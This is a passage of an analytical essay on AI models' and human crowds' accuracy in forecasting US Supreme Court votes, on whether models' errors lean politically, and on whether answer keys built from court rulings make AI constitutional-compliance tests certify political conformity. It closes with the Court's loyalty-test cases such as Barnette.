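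Human crowds are a harder standard. In the prediction league FantasySCOTUS, players earn points for each justice's vote they predict correctly. The crowd's combined forecast picked the winner in 81%, 75% and 83% of cases in the 2021, 2022 and 2023 terms, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Repeat Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2025* (2026) reports that it then fell to 76% before rising to 95% of the 57 cases in the 2025 term. Terms evidently differ a lot in difficulty, so 85% would have been an excellent score in one year and a poor one in the next. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions* analysed more than 600,000 predictions by over 7,000 players.

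Stiglitz trained a language model specifically to beat these standards. He took Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and fine-tuned it on about a thousand decisions from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case the model received information from the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, and estimated the probability that each justice would vote to reverse. A simulation then combined the nine probabilities into a forecast of the winner. Stiglitz kept the 2024 term out of the training and used it as the test:

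| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 65% | 73% |
| Older machine-learning algorithm, rerun by Stiglitz | 68% | 75% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |

The model's six-point lead over the crowd in predicting case outcomes amounts to three or four cases, so another term could easily reverse it. The crowd was clearly better at predicting votes, but players had the advantage of being able to read commentary and wait until just before a decision, while the model's predictions were final as soon as oral argument ended.

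General-purpose models can do about as well without special training. Stiglitz cites work by Amit Haim and colleagues, who prompted several such models to forecast the 2023 term. The models correctly predicted 76% to 82% of case outcomes, below the crowd's 83%.

### Too many party-line splits

Stillwell and Harrington provide the best evidence on how general-purpose models go wrong. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every case argued in the 2025 term. The companies had released all four models before the term began, so none could have learned the outcomes in training. (Newer models have since replaced them.)

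The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well. But Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual accuracy figures overstate the models' ability, because the Court's ordinary ideological alignment accounted for much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes.

The models also systematically predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow, often technical grounds. Courts can often avoid contested constitutional questions this way. For instance, the justices may all agree that a plaintiff has no right to sue while disagreeing deeply about the constitutional claim. Stillwell and Harrington describe the error as predicting too much division, and do not say that it favours liberals or conservatives.

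Isgur, in *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, reports a rougher test with a similar result. Sarah Isgur edits SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, and the piece presents ideas from her book *Last Branch Standing*. She gave a popular AI model, which she does not name, the briefs from each case in the 2024 term:

| Outcome | Model's forecasts | Actual decisions |
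|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 21% | 42% |
| 6–3 | 42% | 15% |

The gap is even wider than the total number of 6–3 votes suggests, because not all of those votes split along party lines. David Lat's *8 Takeaways From The Latest SCOTUS Term* counts only 9% of that term's cases as 6–3 decisions with the three liberals in dissent. In another 6%, the three most conservative justices dissented. Isgur says the model tended to forecast a 6–3 ideological split whenever a case had any political side to it.

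Isgur blames the text that models learn from. She cites research finding that media coverage of the Court used words such as "Democrat", "Republican", "liberal" and "conservative" three times as often in 2023 as in 1980. A model trained on that coverage could learn that the Court usually divides by party. This explanation is plausible, but her test can't confirm it, because the error could also come from what the model was given. It had briefs, which are written to stress conflict, but no transcripts of oral argument. In Stiglitz's tests, adding those transcripts greatly improved forecasts for Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor, but hardly improved them for Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett.

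People make the same mistake. Kirill Muzyka, who won FantasySCOTUS in 2024 and 2025, told The Volokh Conspiracy that many wrong predictions probably come from interpreting oral argument through an existing narrative. He therefore bases his first forecast on what the justices say and considers their past votes and philosophies afterwards. Even so, after the argument in *Galette* in the 2025 term, he was certain that the justices were divided. They ruled unanimously, with no separate opinions.

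Expecting a party-line split is also a good strategy in many of the cases that attract the most attention. Stiglitz's model got 86% of votes right in 6–3 decisions, its best result for any common vote split, compared with 75% in unanimous cases and 66% in 7–2 cases. It picked the winner in 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court releases many of its most controversial rulings. The strategy fails when a politically charged dispute is decided on a technical point. For example, the model was wrong about *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas*, an immigration case that the justices decided unanimously on a question of jurisdiction, meaning a court's power to hear a claim.

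### Forecasts of the best-known cases

The Economist has published forecasts from SCOTUSbot, a tool it introduced in the summer of 2025. The 2026 version creates a "digital twin" of each justice from their votes, speeches and writings, and uses the twins to predict cases.

SCOTUSbot made two forecasts for *Trump v. Barbara*, a case about whether the president could deny citizenship to children born in the United States to parents who were there illegally or on temporary visas. Working from the briefs, the bot predicted that the administration would lose 5–4 or 6–3, according to The Economist's *Our prediction for how SCOTUS will rule on birthright citizenship* (2026). By late May, it was predicting an 8–1 loss for the administration, according to The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026).

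The administration lost, but a contributor to Harvard Law School's *Evaluating Supreme Court's 2025-26 term* counted three dissents and a separate opinion in which Brett Kavanaugh argued that Congress could create exceptions. The 8–1 forecast therefore had two too few dissenters, an error in the liberal direction, and the earlier forecast was closer. A tool built to imitate individual justices can evidently also predict too little division.

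SCOTUSbot picked the winner in two other disputes over presidential power. It forecast that Donald Trump would fail in his attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve, and *Stare Indecisis*, in The New York Review of Books, lists that attempt among the initiatives the Court blocked. It also forecast that Trump would win *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned his power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. He evidently did, since Muzyka describes Sotomayor's opinion against that power as a dissent.

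The bot's three correct predictions of the winner are encouraging but give little evidence of which way it errs. The Economist calls two earlier versions of the bot "reasonably accurate". Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, ran its *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* to compare people with the bot. Neither organisation seems to have published a full scorecard, and a few headline cases would be a poor sample because editors pick them for their political interest.

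Legal AI products did well in another high-profile case, *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had used a geofence warrant, which asks a company for the location records of phones near a crime. After oral argument, lawyers writing in the National Law Review gave the case materials to three products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the ruling against the defendant, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Associated Press thought after the argument that the justices were inclined to allow such warrants, but Feldman reports that the Court held 6–3 that the government had carried out a search. The products expected a liberal result and were broadly right, so their forecasts can't be attributed to a liberal lean, although they could look that way to someone who checked only which side the products picked.

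### How a split becomes a conservative error

Suppose a model predicts a 6–3 conservative decision in two cases, and the justices decide both unanimously, one in the liberal direction and one in the conservative direction. The model's errors are as follows:

| Actual decision | Forecasts too conservative | Forecasts too liberal |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 liberal | 6 | 0 |
| 9–0 conservative | 0 | 3 |
| Both cases | 6 | 3 |

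The model was wrong about all six Republican appointees in the liberal decision and all three Democratic appointees in the conservative one. Its net error over 18 votes is (6 − 3) / 18, or about 17 percentage points in the conservative direction.

That surplus comes from the Court's make-up. The model exaggerated the division between the blocs equally in both cases, but one bloc has twice as many members as the other. If Democratic presidents had appointed six of the justices and the model had predicted 6–3 liberal decisions, the same exaggeration would have produced six errors that were too liberal and three that were too conservative.

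The mix of cases matters too. If a share q of the unanimous decisions is liberal, then a model that always predicts a 6–3 conservative split makes an average surplus per case of

6q − 3(1 − q) = 9q − 3

conservative errors. The surplus disappears when a third of the unanimous decisions are liberal. If fewer than a third are liberal, the same model appears to err in the liberal direction.

A forecaster who knew the exact odds could also show this pattern. For example, a type of case might have a 30% chance of a unanimous liberal decision, a 30% chance of a unanimous conservative one and a 40% chance of a 6–3 conservative split. Each Republican appointee then votes conservative 70% of the time, and each Democratic appointee votes liberal 70% of the time. A forecaster who has to name each justice's most likely vote will predict a party-line split in every such case, although 60% of them will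 be unanimous.

Over ten cases that follow those odds, this forecaster makes 18 errors that are too conservative and 9 that are too liberal. Its 70% vote accuracy is still the best possible, whereas predicting a unanimous conservative decision every time would get only 57% of votes right. A test that counts correct votes can therefore reward the exaggeration that Stillwell and Harrington criticise. This might also explain part of Isgur's result, if her model predicted each justice's vote separately.

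Asking for probabilities solves this problem. A forecaster who gave each Republican appointee a 70% chance of voting conservative and each Democratic appointee a 30% chance would expect 57% of the votes to be conservative. That is exactly the share in the ten cases, so the net directional error would be zero.

For that to work, the stated probabilities have to be well calibrated, so that about 70% of the votes given a 70% chance turn out as forecast. Stiglitz's model came fairly close, with an average gap of about six percentage points between its probabilities and the actual frequencies. But he measured this for votes to reverse, and a model could be well calibrated on reversals while still erring towards one political side.

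### Errors towards reversal

Stiglitz records votes as "reverse" or "affirm", as forecasters of the Supreme Court usually do. His model clearly tended to predict reversal. In eight of the ten cases where it picked the wrong winner, it predicted reversal but the Court affirmed. Stiglitz suggests that the model defaulted to the Court's usual behaviour when the signals in a case were weak.

A vote to reverse is liberal if the lower court's ruling was conservative, and conservative if that ruling was liberal. Isgur reports that in 2025 the Supreme Court reversed ten cases from the Fifth Circuit, the most conservative of the federal appeals courts, and only four from the liberal Ninth Circuit. If most of the rulings under review are conservative, a model that predicts reversal too often will predict too many liberal votes.

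This could offset the conservative surplus from exaggerated splits. A net directional error close to zero might therefore result from two separate mistakes that offset each other, and a model that corrected only one of them would appear to lean.

Results for individual justices are just as hard to translate into a liberal or conservative lean. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 93% of Neil Gorsuch's votes to reverse, but about a third of the reversals it predicted from him were wrong. It erred the other way with Alito, correctly predicting only 58% of his votes to reverse. If the lower courts' rulings were mostly conservative, the predictions were too liberal for Gorsuch and too conservative for Alito, and if the rulings were mostly liberal, those directions would switch. The published figures don't show which was the case.

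The model erred in opposite directions in two of its predictions about Alito and Thomas. In *Thompson v. United States*, the question was whether a law against false statements also covers misleading ones. The model predicted that both justices would vote to uphold the conviction, but they voted for the defendant, so the predictions were too conservative. Stiglitz suspects that the model relied on their usual scepticism towards criminal defendants and gave too little weight to their commitment to a statute's text.

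In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the model predicted that the same two justices would vote against a Texas law requiring sexually explicit websites to check visitors' ages, but they voted to uphold it. A vote for a free-speech claim normally counts as liberal, so the forecasts were too liberal. Stiglitz thinks the model may have learned from the conservative justices' recent use of the First Amendment against government regulation. The justices' past behaviour can explain both errors, so neither has to come from a preference in the model.

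### When one side is easier to predict

Stiglitz's model was more accurate for some justices than for others:

| Justice | Votes correct |
|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% |
| Jackson | 86% |
| Roberts | 77% |
| Kavanaugh | 74% |
| Kagan | 71% |
| Barrett | 70% |
| Thomas | 70% |
| Gorsuch | 70% |
| Alito | 67% |

The model did no better with Elena Kagan, a liberal, than with several conservatives, which is evidence against the idea that it understands liberals better because it shares their views. Another explanation, from Stiglitz, is that liberals are in the minority and have less control over which cases the Court hears, and many of the difficult ones divide the conservatives among themselves. The differences between justices are also uncertain, because each percentage is based on only 53 to 57 votes.

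An early experiment with language models found similarly uneven accuracy across justices. In *Blind Judgement*, Hamilton (2023) trained nine small models, each on the written opinions of a different justice who served around 2015, and had them rule together on 96 real cases. The system did better than chance, and its accuracy for each justice was correlated with the justice's position between legal conservatism and liberalism. The models are far too old to be evidence about current systems. The correlation is also hard to interpret, because each model learned from a different justice's writing, and some justices may reveal more of their thinking on paper.

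A model's accuracy does not determine the direction of its errors. A model could correctly predict 86% of Sotomayor's votes and 67% of Alito's while its errors for each justice were split evenly between liberal and conservative.

### Can a prediction error reveal the model's own lean?

A better test would measure the two blocs separately. If a model exaggerates division, it will make Republican appointees too conservative and Democratic appointees too liberal. A general lean would move both blocs in the same direction. Let R be the net directional error for Republican appointees and D the same figure for Democratic appointees, with conservative errors counted as positive. Then

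exaggerated division = (R − D) / 2

lean in the forecasts = (R + D) / 2

In the example of the two unanimous cases, 6 of the model's 12 forecasts for Republican appointees were too conservative, so R is +50%, and 3 of its 6 forecasts for Democratic appointees were too liberal, so D is −50%. The exaggerated division is 50 percentage points and the lean is zero. By contrast, a model with an R of +20% and a D of +10% would have a conservative lean of 15 points and an exaggerated division of 5 points.

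The formula needs a balanced set of cases. If both unanimous decisions had been liberal, R would have been +100% and D zero, and the same habit would have looked like a conservative lean of 50 points. Researchers would therefore have to give liberal and conservative outcomes equal weight and compare cases with similar vote margins. They would also have to balance reversals and affirmances within each group, or a tendency to predict reversal could still be mistaken for an ideological lean.

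No published study appears to have measured whether models' errors in predicting justices' votes lean liberal or conservative. Stillwell and Harrington show that four leading models predicted too many splits, and Isgur's figures suggest the same, but neither result shows which side the remaining errors favour. Stiglitz sorts his model's errors by reversal and affirmance rather than by ideology. The evidence therefore supports the claim that models exaggerate division among the justices, but not that they consistently err towards liberals or conservatives.

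A single term may also be too short to detect a modest lean. The 57 cases in the 2025 term produced roughly 500 votes, but a model that mispredicts one vote in a case tends to mispredict others in the same case. In the worked example, all six conservative errors came from one misjudged case. There are even fewer constitutional cases. The Supreme Court Database classes only four cases from Stiglitz's test term under the First Amendment and three under due process.

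Even a lean that remained after all these corrections would be ambiguous, because a model's forecast of a justice's vote need not match how the model would vote itself. A model may expect Roberts to be more conservative than he is only because it learned from commentary that describes him that way. Aldahoul and colleagues found models to the left of Roberts when they asked for the models' own votes, but such a model could still predict his votes perfectly. Justice Sotomayor treated successful forecasts as evidence about the Court, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings 'shows we're way too predictable'*.

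Researchers could look for a link between a model's own decisions and its predictions by asking it to decide a new case in one conversation and to predict each justice's vote in another. People often assume that others share their opinions, and a model might do something similar. If it did, its wrong predictions would tend to place justices on the side it had chosen, whether that side was conservative or liberal. A model that made the same errors regardless of its own decision would more likely be mistaken about the justices.

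## Does an answer key built from court rulings certify political conformity?

Anyone can check a forecast of a justice's vote against the actual vote. A test of whether a model respects the Constitution has no comparable record, so its designers have to decide which answers count as correct. If they use the Supreme Court's rulings, the obvious choice, a model could score well on questions that divide the justices just by agreeing with the side that won.

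Whether an answer key built from court rulings certifies political conformity depends mainly on the test questions. Both political sides can agree on what the Court has held, but they often disagree about what the Constitution requires. Grading answers to that second question against the Court's rulings rewards whichever side has been winning.

### The argument in four steps

1. A test of constitutional compliance needs an answer key.
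2. On a contested constitutional question, the key has to take one side.
3. The two sides tend to match the two main political parties.
4. A passing score is therefore partly a record of agreement with one party.

The first step holds for any test that marks answers right or wrong. An examiner could instead grade the quality of a model's reasoning, but that requires a standard for good reasoning, which originalists and living constitutionalists also disagree about.

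The second step is true of a test that asks a model to decide Dobbs, but not of one that asks what the Court held, because the dissenting justices would report the same holding as the majority.

The third step is a matter of degree, and the answer depends heavily on which cases go into the test.

### What the score rewards

Suppose a test has 100 contested questions, and the Court's rulings make the conservative answer correct on 70 of them and the liberal answer correct on 30. Without applying any law, a model that always answers conservatively scores 70, and one that always answers liberally scores 30. If the examiner takes the key from the dissents instead, the scores reverse.

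More generally, let K be the share of conservative answers in the key and p the share of conservative answers that a model gives without regard to the question. Then

expected score = K × p + (1 − K) × (1 − p)

| Model that ignores the law | Key from the rulings (K = 0.7) | Key from the dissents (K = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Always conservative | 70 | 30 |
| Conservative 60% of the time | 54 | 46 |
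| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 |
| Always liberal | 30 | 70 |

Real models can recall some law, but the distortion remains. Suppose two models each recall the Court's answer to 50 of the questions, spread proportionally across the key's conservative and liberal answers, and answer the rest according to their political lean. The conservative model scores 50 + 35 = 85 and the liberal one 50 + 15 = 65. With a pass mark of 70, only the conservative model passes, although both recall the same number of answers. The liberal model would need to recall about 57 answers to pass, while the conservative one could pass without recalling any.

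A 70–30 key is not far-fetched. About two-thirds of the rulings in the 32 cases that Xu and colleagues used were conservative.

### How closely do the sides follow party?

Most Supreme Court decisions don't divide the justices by party. Nearly 14% of the Court's decisions on the merits from 2020 to 2024 split along ideological lines, according to KION's *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court* (2026). The policy magazine City Journal reported that in the term that ended in mid-2026, the justices were unanimous in 25 of 56 signed opinions, and three or four Republican appointees dissented in another 11 cases.

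These figures limit how much party could matter in a test built from all the Court's cases. If 14 of 100 questions came from ideological splits, the conservative majority would have won all 14. A model that answered the other 86 correctly and those 14 along ideological lines would score 100 if it leaned conservative and 86 if it leaned liberal.

But nobody would choose cases at random for a test of contested constitutional questions, and the disputes that attract attention split the justices more often. City Journal counts seven ideological 6–3 splits among nine decisions in one late week of the 2026 term and four among seven in the final week, for a total of 11 of 16, or 69%. A test built from those 16 cases could separate two equally knowledgeable models by 69 percentage points instead of 14.

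The public divides by party too. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the Court blocked New York's limits on attendance at religious services during the COVID-19 pandemic. *A decade-long longitudinal survey* (Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, 2022) found that 53.6% of Americans surveyed supported the Court's position on the issue, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

If equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats took a one-question test keyed to that ruling, about 73% of those who passed would be Republicans. A pass would therefore be fairly good evidence of someone's party but poor evidence of legal knowledge, since the survey respondents gave their own opinions, not their understanding of what the Court had decided.

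The question's wording also overstates the ruling. The option that matched the Court's position was that states "CANNOT prohibit in-person religious gatherings", but the Court only temporarily blocked caps of 10 and 25 people, largely because New York had treated churches and synagogues more strictly than some businesses. A careful lawyer might have answered that a state can restrict worship if it restricts comparable secular gatherings equally. That answer was closer to the law than the "correct" option, but a two-option test would probably have marked it wrong.

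Not every case favours Republicans. The figures for four constitutional cases, as Xu and colleagues list them, show how much the pattern varies:

| Case | Subject | Republicans agreeing with the Court | Democrats agreeing with the Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diocese of Brooklyn* | Limits on worship during the pandemic | 77.4% | 29.0% |
| *Trump v. Vance* | State prosecutors' access to a president's tax records | 28.0% | 85.5% |
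| *Chiafalo v. Washington* | State control over members of the Electoral College | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| *Jones v. Mississippi* | Life sentences for juveniles | 36.0% | 22.0% |

The majority Republican answer matched the Court's ruling in two of these four cases, and so did the majority Democratic answer. In *Jones*, most people in both parties disagreed with the Court. An answer key built from rulings therefore favours one party only if the mix of cases favours that party.

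That mix changes from year to year, even when the justices stay the same. *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward* (Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, 2026) compared the Court with the public in six surveys from 2020 to 2025. The Court was to the right of the average American every time, but the difference was statistically significant in only three of the six years. A key drawn from the 2022 rulings would have favoured Republicans more than one drawn from the 2023 rulings. Jessee and colleagues can't tell whether the justices moderated after the backlash to Dobbs or took different cases, but either would change the key.

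The third step therefore holds only for some sets of questions. It is strongest for a test that focuses on famous, recent disputes, which is probably the kind of test people would most want to write.

### An unchanged answer that passes and then fails

Suppose a test asks whether a state may ban abortion before a fetus is viable, and a model answers "no" every time. That answer was correct under Roe and Casey until 24 June 2022, when the Supreme Court's decision in Dobbs made it wrong.

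Marking the answer wrong is fair if the test asks what current law is, but harder to defend if it asks what the Constitution requires, because neither the text of the Fourteenth Amendment nor the model's argument had changed overnight. The five justices who voted to overrule Roe would have failed the test on 23 June, and the three dissenters would have failed it a day later. Clarence Thomas voted to overrule Roe in 1992, in dissent, and again in 2022, in the majority, so a key that followed the Court would have marked his view wrong for thirty years before marking it right.

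A single appointment can have a similar effect. In May 2020 the Court refused, by five votes to four, to block California's pandemic limits on church attendance. In November, after Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it blocked New York's limits in the Diocese case, also by five votes to four. The two states' rules differed, so the rulings don't strictly contradict each other, but a model that consistently deferred to public health officials would have matched the Court in May and not in November.

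### Five possible keys

An examiner who doesn't want to rely on the Court can build the key from something else, but a pass then certifies something else as well:

| Source of the key | What a pass certifies | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Current holdings | The model gives the answers the Court now gives | The side that has been winning, recently conservatives more often than liberals |
| Text alone | The model reads the words as the examiner does | Depends on how the examiner treats gaps in the text |
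| Expert consensus | The model agrees with the people the examiner counts as experts | Probably liberals, if the experts are American law professors |
| Public opinion | The model agrees with most people in a survey | Whichever side is more popular on the issue |
| Agreement across rival methods | The model gives answers that originalists and their critics both accept | Neither side much, but few contested questions qualify |

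A model that opposed affirmative action would pass under two of these keys and fail under the third. Under current holdings, most universities may not consider an applicant's race. A key based on public opinion would give the same answer, since most respondents to Jessee and colleagues' survey, Democrats included, supported the Court's 2023 decision. But a key based on what academics think the Fourteenth Amendment originally meant would give the opposite answer, if Coan and Surden are right about the academic consensus.

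**Text alone** is a less neutral key than it sounds, because the Constitution doesn't explicitly address many of the things people argue over. An examiner might adopt the rule that a right or power doesn't exist unless the text mentions it. That rule gives the conservative answer on abortion but the liberal one on the president's power to dismiss officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the six Republican appointees held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, without giving a reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Constitution does not mention a presidential power to dismiss officials. The majority inferred it from history and from the clause that gives the president "the executive power".

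Even explicit constitutional text can support more than one reading. ChatGPT and Claude disagreed about whether "soldier" in the Third Amendment could cover a state governor, and Coan and Surden (2024) concluded in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* that neither answer was wrong in any straightforward sense. Someone writing an answer key from the text alone would still have to mark one of them wrong.

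Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that such choices can't be avoided, because the meaning of a legal text depends partly on normative judgements about what is reasonable or desirable, as well as on facts about language. They make this argument about textualism, the view that judges should apply the ordinary meaning of a law's words, and extend it to most modern forms of originalism.

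Pruss and Allen give the example of a sign that says "no vehicles in the park". A dictionary may define a vehicle as a means of carrying something, which would include a baby stroller. But few people would call a stroller in a park a vehicle, and even fewer would if they considered what harm the rule was meant to prevent. A judge has to decide how much of that context counts, and Pruss and Allen argue that no fact about language can settle this.

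They find the same problem in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), on whether a ban on firing people "because of" their sex protects gay employees. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Samuel Alito both claimed to follow the text. Gorsuch reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men would not have fired a woman for the same thing, so the man's sex played a part. Alito replied that hardly anyone in 1964, when Congress passed the law, would have understood it that way. The justices disagreed about whether the attitudes of 1964 were part of the text's context, and anyone writing a text-only answer key would have to settle that first.

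This argument is convincing for hard cases but weaker as a claim about legal meaning in general. Pruss and Allen themselves say that the sign clearly bans cars, so an examiner could safely mark that answer. But most contested constitutional questions are more like asking whether the sign bans strollers, and for those, a key based only on the text mainly records how the examiner reads it.

An examiner could also ask a language model to read the text and use its answers as the key. But then someone has to check the model. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams did this for the word "vehicle" by trying different prompts until GPT's answers resembled those in an earlier survey of people. Pruss and Allen object that this procedure assumes the survey was right and then reproduces it. Grimmelmann and colleagues similarly ask whether such methods measure what they are supposed to.

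Expert consensus makes a good answer key for matters such as the date of a statute or the facts of an old case, where experts agree for reasons that both sides respect. On contested questions, the key depends heavily on who counts as an expert. American law professors are mostly liberal, so a panel of them would produce a different key from a panel of federal judges appointed by Republican presidents. A panel's members might also agree because they share a political outlook.

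**Public opinion** has some appeal as an answer key in a democracy, but constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majorities, so a poll would be an odd way to check whether a model respects them. A key based on polls could also count a correct statement of the law as wrong. Only 29.4% of survey respondents agreed with the Court in *Jones*, for example, yet its ruling is binding. Chief Justice Roberts once wondered aloud, during oral argument about a statute, whether polling 100 ordinary speakers of English would be the best way to find its ordinary meaning. Pruss and Allen reply that a judge who handed the decision to a poll would be failing to do a judge's job, though this objection doesn't apply directly to a test, which isn't a court.

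**Agreement across rival methods** is the fairest of the five keys but covers the fewest questions. It would include the minimum age for a senator and exclude abortion. Unanimous rulings by justices with different philosophies are a rough substitute. There are plenty of them, but many concern statutes or narrow procedural points. Someone must still decide which methods count for this key, and a single method doesn't always give one answer. Both sides in *Slaughter* argued from the history of the founding period and reached opposite conclusions.

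### The conservation of judgment

Coan and Surden call this pattern the "law of conservation of judgment". They argue that nobody can remove moral and political judgement from constitutional interpretation, only move it from one stage to another. A judge who asks a language model to decide a case, for instance, still has to choose the model, the wording of the prompt and the method of interpretation.

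Coan and Surden were writing about judges who use AI, but their point applies equally to tests. The examiner exercises judgement in choosing the cases, the wording and the source of the key, after which marking a multiple-choice test requires none. The final score doesn't show those choices, so a reader can't tell whether an 85 came from questions about a random sample of rulings or about rulings from the two most divisive weeks of a term.

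Coan and Surden acknowledge that their "law" is a loose analogy, and moving judgement around can still be useful. An examiner who writes and publishes a key in advance has to apply the same standard to every model, and critics can inspect that standard. This is better than letting someone decide case by case whether an answer seems constitutional. Coan and Surden also accept that some constitutional questions have clear answers, for which a key requires very little judgement.

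### The best reply: ask what the law is

Defenders of a key built from current holdings can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion. The Court's holdings are law whether or not anyone likes them. A lawyer who told a client in Mississippi that the US Constitution still protects abortion would be giving bad advice, whatever the lawyer's reasons for preferring Roe, and marking a model wrong for the same answer isn't partisan.

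This reply works because people can obey a ruling they think is mistaken, as lower-court judges routinely do. A test can likewise separate knowing the law from agreeing with it by asking "What is the law now?" instead of "What does the Constitution require?" A liberal model and a conservative one could then both score 100 on the 100-question test, because neither would have to agree with any of the rulings.

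A test could also observe a model's conduct. An examiner might have the model process applications for handgun permits, or advise a company on what it may spend during an election, and check whether the model follows *Heller* and *Citizens United*. Its score wouldn't change if it said in another conversation that the Court should overrule both.

This reply seems right for settled questions. It defeats the second step of the argument, since a key can record what the Court held without implying that the Court was correct. The Court's politics still determine what the law is, but that is a feature of the legal system, and a test that reported the law differently would be inaccurate. A pass would show that a model knows or follows the present Court's rulings, and advertising that as loyalty to the Constitution would be misleading.

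Political views might influence factual answers as well. In their 2021 survey, Jessee and colleagues asked people how they expected the Court to rule. Democrats expected it to be about as moderate as it had been in 2020, although it had since moved sharply to the right. Either wishful thinking or outdated information could explain this. Similarly, a model that wrongly reports a liberal answer as current law might have a liberal lean, or might just have learned from text that predates the ruling. The test is right to count the answer as a legal error in either case.

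### Where the reply runs out

"What is the law now?" is a good question only if it has an answer. The *Slaughter* litigation shows three ways it might not have one.

*Slaughter* left some questions open. It dealt with the FTC, but dozens of other agencies have similar rules that protect their leaders from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says only that those rules now appear to be on precarious footing. The Court also didn't decide whether Congress can protect Tax Court judges, or whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint. The most accurate answer to these questions is "unsettled", perhaps with a probability attached. If the test allows only "yes" or "no", whoever writes the key has to guess how far the majority's reasoning extends, and the three dissenters thought the majority had given no clear way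 to tell.

Other precedents are still formally in force but visibly losing the Court's support. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a unanimous Court held that the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner only for reasons such as neglect of duty. By 2024 the Court had narrowed that ruling and criticised its reasoning without overruling it. Donald Trump nevertheless dismissed the commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025. A district court ordered her reinstatement, and the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that order because it considered the 1935 ruling binding. The Supreme Court then let the dismissal stand while it considered the case, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. In June 2026 it overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

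If a test in early 2026 had asked whether the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner at will, the correct answer under precedent would have been "no". But Slaughter was already out of office with the Supreme Court's permission, and a good lawyer would have told her that the precedent formally protected her but would probably be overruled. A yes-or-no key can't record that answer. Under such a key, the appeals court would also have counted as compliant and the president as non-compliant, a few months before the Supreme Court sided with the president.

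Tests of conduct are hard to score when officials act on their own reading of the Constitution. The Trump administration dismissed dozens of officials on the theory that the laws protecting them were unconstitutional. Before June 2026, a model that helped draft those dismissals could be seen as helping to break a statute that the Court had upheld, or as helping to bring a test case that the government went on to win. The later rulings did not vindicate the theory for every independent board. The Court accepted it for the FTC in *Slaughter*, but on the same day upheld similar protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

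Open defiance of a court order is easier to mark, since nearly all American lawyers agree that the parties to a case must obey the judgment. They agree much less about whether a ruling also binds officials who weren't parties. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Court held that Congress could not ban slavery in the federal territories. Abraham Lincoln accepted that the decision settled Dred Scott's own case but not that it settled national policy, and in 1862 he signed a law banning slavery in the territories. A test based on the Court's holdings would have marked that law as unconstitutional. Whether the elected branches must follow the Court's reading beyond the case it decided is itself a contested constitutional question, and using the Court's rulings as the answer key presupposes that they must.

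## How has the law treated tests of constitutional loyalty and political neutrality?

The U.S. Supreme Court considered government tests of people's loyalty to the Constitution in four cases between 1943 and 1972. It accepted that governments may teach the Constitution, demand lawful conduct and require a general promise of support, but it was much more suspicious of tests that examined a person's political opinions. Those distinctions are useful for testing models, although some of the reasons for them apply only to people.

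### Teaching the Constitution and compelling belief

In January 1942, West Virginia's Board of Education ordered public school pupils to salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. Schools expelled children who refused, and their parents faced fines of up to $50 and up to thirty days in jail. Jehovah's Witnesses refused because they considered the flag a graven image, and the Bible forbids bowing down to graven images. The Supreme Court had upheld a similar rule in 1940.

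In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Robert Jackson wrote for the majority that a state may require pupils to study the country's history and system of government, but may not make them declare a belief. He wrote that "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics". The ruling protected anyone who objected, whether or not their reasons were religious.

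Two of Jackson's arguments apply directly to answer keys. First, an authority that can prescribe a patriotic creed can also amend it. Even the pledge contains disputable claims, since "liberty and justice for all" might strike some people as an overstatement if it describes the country as it is. Second, if schools impose an ideology, every party has to try to control the schools or, failing that, weaken them. An official test that decided which models people could use would probably lead parties to fight over it in the same way.

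Hugo Black and William O. Douglas, who had voted the other way in 1940, added that "words uttered under coercion are proof of loyalty to nothing but self-interest".

Felix Frankfurter, in dissent, agreed that compelling belief was wrong but denied that the flag salute did so. He thought the law dealt with outward behaviour, and the children and their parents remained free to say publicly that the gesture meant nothing to them. The justices therefore disagreed mainly about whether requiring children to recite a pledge amounted to compelling belief. Frankfurter also complained that thirteen justices had over the years found such rules constitutional, and that the Court had now outlawed them because of two changes of mind.

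### What "attachment" to the Constitution requires

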